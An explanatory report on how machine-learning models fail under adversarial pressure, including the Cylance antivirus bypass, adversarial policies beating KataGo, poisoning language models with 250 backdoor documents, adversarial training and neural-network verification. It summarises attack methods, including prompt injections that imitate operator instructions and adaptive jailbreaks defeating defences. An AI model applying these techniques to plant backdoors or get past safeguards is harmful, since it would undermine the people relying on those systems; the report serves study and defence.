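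Researchers gave altered digits that their network had misread to two other kinds of model, to see whether they would make the same mistakes. A simple linear classifier gave the network's wrong answer for 54.6% of the digits, and for 84.6% of those it also misread. A very different model, which responds only to inputs close to stored examples, gave the network's wrong answer for 16.0% of the digits. Errors therefore often transfer between similar models, but an attacker can't count on it.

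Because attacks can transfer between models, an opponent without access to a classified detector can still practise on a public one, which weakens secrecy as a defence. Shipp and colleagues considered the question of transfer especially relevant to governments, whose models may not be openly available. They also cited evidence from poisoning research that simple changes to the training procedure could make a previously successful attack fail.

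### The antivirus bypass of 2019

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied on machine learning. They analysed the product and found that its scoring strongly favoured files containing text associated with a certain video game. Adding such text to a malicious file could change its score enough to avoid detection without changing what the file did. They claimed in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

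CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the attack's reported success rate at about 85% and said that Cylance's own tests gave 50%. It judged that the attacker's effort would be low on either estimate. That seems right, since an attacker with a copy of the product can discard the files that fail. SecurityWeek reported that Cylance played down the impact, but Cylance also stated in CERT/CC's *Cylance Affected* (2019) that it had fully fixed the flaw and sent the update to customers automatically.

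The case is valuable because it involves real malware and a commercial product, and the researchers needed no more access than a determined customer could get. It is less clear how far the lesson extends to other products. CERT/CC noted that Cylance had made some uncommon design choices to let approved software through, but it treated the reliance on specific details as an example of a common weakness in machine learning. A test on ordinary malware would probably have missed the problem, because such malware would not normally contain text from a game.

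### Superhuman Go programs

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable model would be free of such blind spots. The best programs play far better than any human, they learn against an opponent by playing themselves, and an attacker can make only legal moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by rewarding it for winning thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, so this was a gray-box attack. An early version won by getting KataGo to end games too soon. The researchers added a fixed rule to prevent this, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new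 attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched longer, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

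Human amateurs could beat the attacking program, so Wang and colleagues had not simply built a better Go program. Nobody had found the weakness through ordinary use, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. When the attacking program played other superhuman programs unchanged, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People transferred the ring strategy more reliably. After studying the game records, one of the researchers, an expert Go player, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer, and other people later used the strategy against several more programs.

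KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing training on hand-made positions, the second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. The researchers trained new attackers against each finished defence.

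| Defended program | Search steps per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
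| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences generally made attacks harder, and one attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched eight times as far. But nearly all the successful attackers used some variant of the ring, which a novice can learn to avoid. The defended programs had learned to counter particular examples of the ring without learning the general idea. The one successful attacker that didn't use the ring won 91% of its games with a wholly new trick.

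These experiments are strong evidence against inferring robustness from skill. KataGo was far better at Go than any vehicle detector is at detecting vehicles, and Go has fixed rules and complete information, yet an opponent with fewer resources found a way to beat it. The results are from 2024, however, and newer versions of KataGo may resist such attacks better. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

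### 250 poisoned documents

An opponent who can influence the training data may be able to plant a weakness rather than search for one. A planted fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so it gets a normal score on a test set without the trigger.

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and almost anyone can contribute to it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models looked safer under this assumption because they train on more data, so an attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13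 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of it would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the much smaller data sets used to adjust a finished model, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

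A plausible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the dilution. Whatever the reason, developers can't rely on the volume of clean data for protection. This matters to armed forces because they use commercial models. The Pentagon already offers several through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

ExecutiveGov also reported that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", which goes beyond the evidence. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless fault and an easy one to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, or whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment,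 the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and additional training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study shows that very few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a model in service.

An opponent can also influence the training data of image models. ExecutiveGov relays an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which a force alters how its own vehicles look in images the other side will train on. The Maven team's use of photographs of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv shows how such images could reach a model, though nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with those photographs.

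### Patches, tyres and the limits of laboratory attacks

Changing every pixel by 1/255 requires control of the digital image after the camera has taken it. An opponent without that control can change only the scene. Researchers have therefore studied adversarial patches, patterns that cover a small part of an object but can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. A patch has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, and the camera must still resolve its details. Some physical attacks are much simpler. FAR.AI shows one against the image model CLIP that requires only writing in the picture and no programming.

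Crude objects may also cause a model to miss a target. Russian crews have laid tyres on parked aircraft, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said, as an example, that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the plane. Her remark explains a possible purpose, but she gave no rate of missed aircraft, and the tyres may also have offered some protection against small drones.

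DARPA's *SABER* programme aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems. DARPA says in the programme description that researchers usually test such attacks in simulations or in physical settings with "relatively pristine control". It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". This does not mean the risks are low, and an armed force that had succeeded with such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

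FAR.AI's 2023 assessment sounds more alarming than DARPA's. The organisation knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Tseng and colleagues note that safeguards on language models have also failed against inputs designed to defeat them. These judgements are compatible with DARPA's because "well-resourced" includes having access to the system or its training data. KataGo's attackers could query its network as often as they liked, and Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. An army facing a classified detector may encounter it only a few times, briefly, and never learn whether an adversarial patch worked. It might obtain a copy from a crashed drone, but the next software update could make the copy less useful.

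The same assumptions are far more realistic in network defence. A criminal can buy an antivirus product, test files against it in private and see the result each time. Laboratory results are therefore most likely to carry over to systems that face constant probing, which Hoffman contrasts with episodic engagements.

For the army, ordinary camouflage may be the better choice. It requires no knowledge of the model and can also hide a vehicle from human analysts. The failures of automatic targeting reported from Ukraine came from camouflage, snow and missing turrets, not from computed patterns. A computed patch could still be worthwhile against a detector that can recognise vehicles under netting, but the army would first need a way to test the patch.

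## How far can training make a model robust?

Training lowers a model's average loss on the examples it receives. To make the model more robust, engineers can change the examples or replace the average with a stricter target. Most methods for handling new places and seasons change the examples. The main defence against attacks does both, by generating examples during training that are as hard as possible for the current model.

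### Broader data, augmentation and pretraining

The simplest method is to keep the training objective and add data from more environments. Once a desert collection includes plenty of snow images, a feature that fails in snow no longer lowers the average loss much, so training stops favouring it. The main cost is collecting and labelling images. Maven's performance in Ukraine, for example, recovered after retraining on new satellite images. The method helps only with conditions already recorded.

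Augmentation creates varied training examples from images a developer already has. Before each training step, the algorithm alters every image at random, for instance by cropping, rotating or darkening it, and keeps the label. This adds almost no work, but the engineer has to guess what will vary in use. Darkening desert photographs may prepare a detector for dusk, but it won't produce images of tanks without turrets.

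Training on random alterations also prepares a model poorly for an opponent. If a photograph fools a model at 2 of 100 possible angles, random rotation will produce one of those angles in about one training pass in 50, whereas an opponent will use one every time. Mądry reports in *Machine Learning* that rotating and shifting pictures was enough to fool leading vision models, and that augmentation did not seem to help.

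Developers can also train on synthetic images from a generative model. Because the model learns from existing images, it is better at producing more examples of familiar conditions than examples of conditions missing from those images. Synthetic images have produced their clearest measured gains in training against attacks, where the problem is often getting enough examples.

Large-scale pretraining applies the broad-data idea to data collected from the web, and someone else usually pays for it. It can make a model much more robust, as with CLIP on sketches, but mostly to conditions that the web data already covers.

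### Training for the worst group

Suppose the data already include some snow, but too little to affect the average. Worst-group training changes the objective. With θ for the model's parameters and g for a group of examples, such as all the snow images, it looks for

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm gives each group a weight and measures the loss on each group at every step. It multiplies each weight by e^(η · loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss. For example, if the desert and snow groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, then with η = 1 their weights become 0.31 and 0.69. Snow keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to that of desert.

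The even detector would score better than the desert specialist under this objective. The objective adds little computation, but someone has to label each training image with its group, and it offers no protection in a group that nobody listed. A large network can also memorise a hundred snow images. Its training loss is then near zero in every group, so the group weights have almost no effect, even if the model still fails on new snow images.

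Researchers have proposed many other specialised methods for domain generalisation, which means doing well in environments absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, each spanning several environments. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best specialised methods on every dataset. Earlier comparisons had been inconsistent, partly in how researchers chose which version of a model to keep. A team that picks the version with the best score in the "unseen" environment has in effect already seen that environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing which version to keep.

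Later results are broadly consistent with this. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues tried existing methods for distribution shift on the WILDS data sets, and a gap between performance in familiar and new conditions remained. But the 2025 work by Salaudeen and colleagues on misleading averages suggests that the specialised methods may still be useful. If a benchmark's average hides the harm that spurious features do in some groups, it may also hide the benefit of a method that removes those features. A buyer should ask a vendor of such a method to compare it with well-tuned ordinary training on the same data and to report results for each group separately.

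### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs that the algorithm generates as it goes. The objective puts the opponent's problem inside the developer's:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

L is the loss, E is the average over the training data, and Δ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner part finds the alteration to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters to lower that loss. In the most studied version, Δ allows each colour value to change by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

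Trying every alteration is impossible, so the algorithm approximates the inner maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten small attack steps of 2/255 each:

δ_new = clip( δ_old + (2/255) · sign(gradient of the loss) ).

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering a value would increase the loss, and clipping keeps the total change to each value within 8/255. For a colour value of 120, the algorithm might start with a random alteration of +3, making it 123. If the loss rises as the value rises, the next two steps bring the alteration to +5 and then +7. The step after that would bring it to +9, but clipping limits it to +8. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step reduces the alteration to +6. The algorithm adjusts all the other values in the same way at the same time,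 and it recalculates the gradient at every step because the image has changed.

After ten steps, the algorithm computes the loss on the altered image with the original label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. It then generates new attacks on the next batch using the updated model, so there is no fixed set of attacks for the model to memorise. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a loss that balances performance on attacked and ordinary images. They estimate that each training iteration takes about nine times the usual computation.

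Training with a single large attack step takes less computation but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for several single-step recipes. At a permitted change of 12/255, the simplest one produced a model that was 80.23% accurate on ordinary images and 0.00% accurate under strong attack. Two improved recipes reached 30% and 32% under attack but were less accurate on ordinary images, so selecting a model by ordinary accuracy alone would have favoured the one that failed.

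Training for longer can make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. Developers therefore have to monitor accuracy on a separate set of attacked images to decide when to stop.

### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Researchers have long used it to compare defences. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public ranking. It scores each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. The table shows some of the progress in the ranking for changes of up to 8/255.

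| Training | Year | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, no extra images | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same larger network, extra images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Same type of network, synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Still larger network, more synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

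The last row shows a model by Bartoldson and colleagues. It was still first in the spring 2026 copies of the ranking, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The ranking contains no model from after 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models.

An increase from 0% to almost 74% is a large gain, but an opponent can still find a successful alteration for about one picture in four. The score is also an upper limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower it.

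### An estimated ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the rest of the gap. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it reduces to

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and data grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a plateau at about 90% under attack.

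The best model trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates across roughly nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means little, but it is good evidence against simply scaling up the 2024 recipe. Better recipes can help. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher.

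The plateau is below 100% partly because the attack makes some test images invalid. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model and classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

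Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the images were designed to fool the network rather than people. The agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. But the invalid images are a problem for the benchmark, since a perfect score would require a model to call something a horse when people see a different animal. Even with those images removed, the best model scores 17 points below the human estimate.

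Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it saw, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using

d = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²),

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d equals k. Real photographs of one class had a d of about 10. For an ordinary network, the images it confidently placed in one class had a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. When a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture has a point of that region nearby, and an attacker only has to find it.

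Among the 18 networks in the study, those with smaller regions tended to withstand attack better, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust were still far from human perception. The 2026 preprint supports the link with correlations and a simplified mathematical model, so it doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. The results do suggest that current adversarial training has brought networks only part of the way to human perception.

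### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A model can get very high accuracy by adding up many weak clues, but an opponent can fool the model by shifting all of those clues slightly.

Suppose a vehicle's outline gives the right answer 95% of the time. The image also contains 10,000 weak clues, such as faint textures. Each averages +0.03 when a vehicle is present and −0.03 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1. A single clue is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

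If an opponent shifts every clue by 0.06, the vehicle's +0.03 becomes −0.03, and the average is right only 0.13% of the time. If the outline registers as +1 or −1, a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it. A model that uses only the outline is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by almost five points.

No model can avoid this, even with unlimited training data. After the attack, most vehicle images have an outline that indicates "vehicle" and textures that indicate "no vehicle". The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of empty scenes where the outline wrongly indicates a vehicle. A model with 99% accuracy on ordinary images must classify at least four-fifths of those scenes correctly as empty, so it must also misclassify at least four-fifths of the matching attacked vehicle images as empty. Its accuracy under attack can therefore be at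 most 0.95 / 0.05 × 1% = 19%.

Real images do seem to contain clues of this kind. In a 2019 experiment that Mądry also describes, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a network assigned it to the wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set was full of dogs labelled "cat". A network trained on it still classified 78% of ordinary cat and dog pictures correctly. The alterations therefore carried information about real cats and dogs that people could not see.

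Some of the accuracy loss comes from a shortage of data, which is a more tractable problem. Mądry cites a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about an artificial problem in which one example is enough to learn a classifier with over 99% accuracy, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the size of the input. For real data, the CIFAR-10 table includes 2020 results for the same network with and without extra images. The extra images raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ordinary pictures and by 8.7 points under attack.

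The current penalty for robustness depends heavily on the task and the choice of comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

| Images and permitted change | All robust models, against a similar ordinary network | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −7.6 points | −5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −17.5 points | −21.2 points |
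| ImageNet, 4/255 | −8.5 points | −13.1 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, with larger images. The first column is closer to the accuracy lost through adversarial training alone, but about half of its comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a score for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points. The second column shows the accuracy a buyer gives up by not choosing the most accurate model available, which may also differ in its design and training data.

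The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models from 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate than that year's best ordinary model, and those from 2024 were 14 points behind. Combining models can also help. One RobustBench entry mixes an accurate network with a robust one and scores 95.19% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, slightly above the ranking's ordinary network, and 69.71% under attack, four points below the record.

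Losing several points of accuracy may be worthwhile if opponents can submit altered digital images to the model. The loss is much harder to justify for a drone's vehicle detector if opponents can change only the physical scene, because the detector would make more mistakes on every mission to resist an attack that may never happen.

### Thirteen defences that failed

Few of the many published defences claimed to be more robust than adversarial training, with fewer drawbacks, have held up under testing. An early copy of the RobustBench ranking, from about the end of 2020, includes four published defences with 89% to 94% accuracy on ordinary images but less than 2% under AutoAttack.

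An attack can fail even when the model is not robust. For example, a defence might round every colour value in an image to one of a few levels before the model receives it. A small change in a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The model itself may be no more robust than before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still apply it but ignore it when calculating the gradient, which restores a useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that any proposed defence needs to be tested against attacks designed after it is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

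Researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences recently published at three leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks on these defences without breaking them. Tramèr and colleagues found that some attack strategies worked against several defences, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to be fitted to its target.

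Combining defences offers less protection than it might seem to. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them not much harder to beat than the individual defences. The combinations had appeared effective against attacks designed for the unprotected model.

Measured accuracy also depends on how testers combine results from different attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different 30% of images. Reporting the result of a single attack gives 70% accuracy. An opponent would use whichever attack works on each image, which leaves 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second calculation.

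RobustBench tries to reduce the problem by excluding defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run their own optimisation for each input, since these often only make attacks harder to compute. Even so, a standard test can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, an add-on from 2024 that filters out small variations inside a network, raised the record-holding model's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to a later copy of the RobustBench ranking, a further attack designed to get past the filter reduced the score to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original model's. Bunzel's comparison, from July 2026, still uses the uncorrected 75.28%.

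A defence that nobody has attacked properly is therefore untested, however good its published score. The most useful evidence comes from a serious attempt to break it by people who know exactly how it works and would gain from succeeding. Developers are badly placed to provide that evidence themselves, as the thirteen cases show.

### The same pattern with language models

Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. They are meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which adaptive attackers got past every defence they tried, 12 in one study and eight in the other.

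Some of the 12 defences tested in the first of those studies, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), had trained the model to resist injected instructions. The attackers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful attempts. The program often succeeded by making its text look like instructions from the system's operator. The study concludes that these defences offered no meaningful security against an adaptive attacker. It attributes the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks, which had also failed for image models. According to the study, training works only when the algorithm searches for new attacks during training. Even then, the benefit applies to the kinds of attack included in the search.

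*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's model, similarly criticises academic tests that use non-adaptive attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) adds that attackers learn from each blocked attempt while the defence usually stays the same. In its tests, two adaptive jailbreak methods defeated both fixed defences examined.

The pattern has clearly continued, but "defeated" can cover a wide range of outcomes. A defence that forces an attacker to spend weeks making thousands of queries is worth having, especially if someone notices the queries. A buyer would learn more from attackers' success rates within a stated time and number of queries than from a count of broken defences.

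### Does robustness carry over?

Croce and colleagues applied heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the other three managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is one of a collection of corruptions that also includes noise and blur, and adversarial training does help on average across the whole collection. An army that chose a model for its resistance to attack could therefore make its detector much worse in fog, and an average over weather and sensor faults would not reveal the problem.

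Staying accurate under natural changes doesn't make a model resistant to attack either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial robustness to below 10% accuracy. CLIP's broad pretraining doesn't protect it. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP confidently matched to a description varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and the result was much the same for a description made of random letters.

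Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. For example, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value excludes a sticker that covers a twentieth of the picture, because the sticker can change the values under it by up to 255/255, about 32 times the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models using several measures of how much an image has changed, and reports finding worst-case failures that a single measure missed. Similarly, the defended Go programs' protection against the ring attack did not extend to a new attack.

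Developers can include several kinds of change in training, but each makes training more expensive and can reduce accuracy on the others. For a vehicle detector, it makes sense to start with changes known to occur, such as snow, new sensors and camouflage, and to test each one separately. Adversarial training against small digital changes should come first only where an opponent can make them.

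## What can be proven about a model's robustness?

A score under attack holds only until someone finds a stronger attack. A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a model f, an input x and a set Δ of permitted changes, it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ.

The proof covers every change in the set, but no other inputs or kinds of change. It also shows only that the output stays the same, not that it is correct. If a detector mislabels a tank as "rock", a proof can guarantee that the label stays "rock" under every change in the set.

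Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a model's answer is both correct and certified. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report both limits for a small network trained to be easy to certify. The test used tiny CIFAR-10 images and allowed changes of up to 8/255. The network classified 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly, and a program proved robustness for 35.49%. The program ran out of time on another 1.34%, so the true accuracy under the worst permitted attack is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

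The record-holding adversarially trained network scored 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. Its true worst-case accuracy is probably well above 37%. A buyer who required proven robustness would lose 36 points of accuracy on ordinary images, and probably much real robustness too.

### Bounding layers and splitting cases

Formal verification analyzes the network's own arithmetic. In a common type of network, each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This second step is called a ReLU and written max(0, z), where z is the total. A node is active when it outputs its total and inactive when it outputs zero.

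The quickest method calculates a range for every node. It starts with the permitted range of each input value, calculates the lowest and highest values that each node in the first layer could take, and uses those ranges to do the same for each following layer until it reaches the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

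Ranges can be too wide, as a toy network with one input x and two nodes illustrates:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and y must stay below 1.5. Each node ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives y a range of 0 to 2 and can't prove the requirement. This range is too wide because the method allows both nodes to be 1 at once, which never happens. Splitting the range of x at 0 solves this. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every allowed value of x, so the requirement holds.

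Conservative methods stop after calculating ranges, and either certify an input or leave it undecided. Exhaustive methods keep splitting the problem into cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. Each node can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Useful programs therefore have to avoid most of the splits.

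### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes and receives five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. The network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

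These inputs make the networks unusually suitable for proof, because "another aircraft directly ahead" can be defined simply as ranges of distance and angle, while "a picture of a car" has no such simple definition. A proof can therefore cover a whole region of airspace instead of the surroundings of one recorded example. Earlier certification work simulated 1.5 million encounters, but could not rule out a fault in situations that fell between the simulated ones.

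Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex and used it to check ten requirements. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets some nodes break the max(0, z) rule. It then repairs these nodes one at a time, and splits a node into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, one requirement took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

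Two of the requirements were that, under stated conditions, a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved both for all 42 networks they tested. For another requirement, the program found an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

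A third result shows that a requirement can itself be wrong, which the program cannot detect. The requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

The proofs are also limited to the advice, so they don't establish that two aircraft won't collide. Proving that would require combining these results with a model of how the aircraft move when they follow the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

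### The 2026 verification competition

Verification programs have become much faster since 2017. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs them on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a time limit of less than two minutes per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition has also grown. Its main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, compared with 16 a year earlier in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in that track, or 94%. It combines careful bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Its results varied a good deal between tasks:

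| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 18 cases in the last row allow a change to only one pixel, so the row is weaker evidence of a breakthrough in scale than it appears. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof, which depends more on how many nodes the permitted changes could switch on or off. The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed in practice, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones.

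A network can be accurate without being provably robust. Two of the traffic-sign networks classified more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no program proved a single case. The malware results look better, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe the changes their proofs cover. A proof that covers only small changes to the values in a file would not have covered the Cylance bypass, in which the attackers added whole passages of text.

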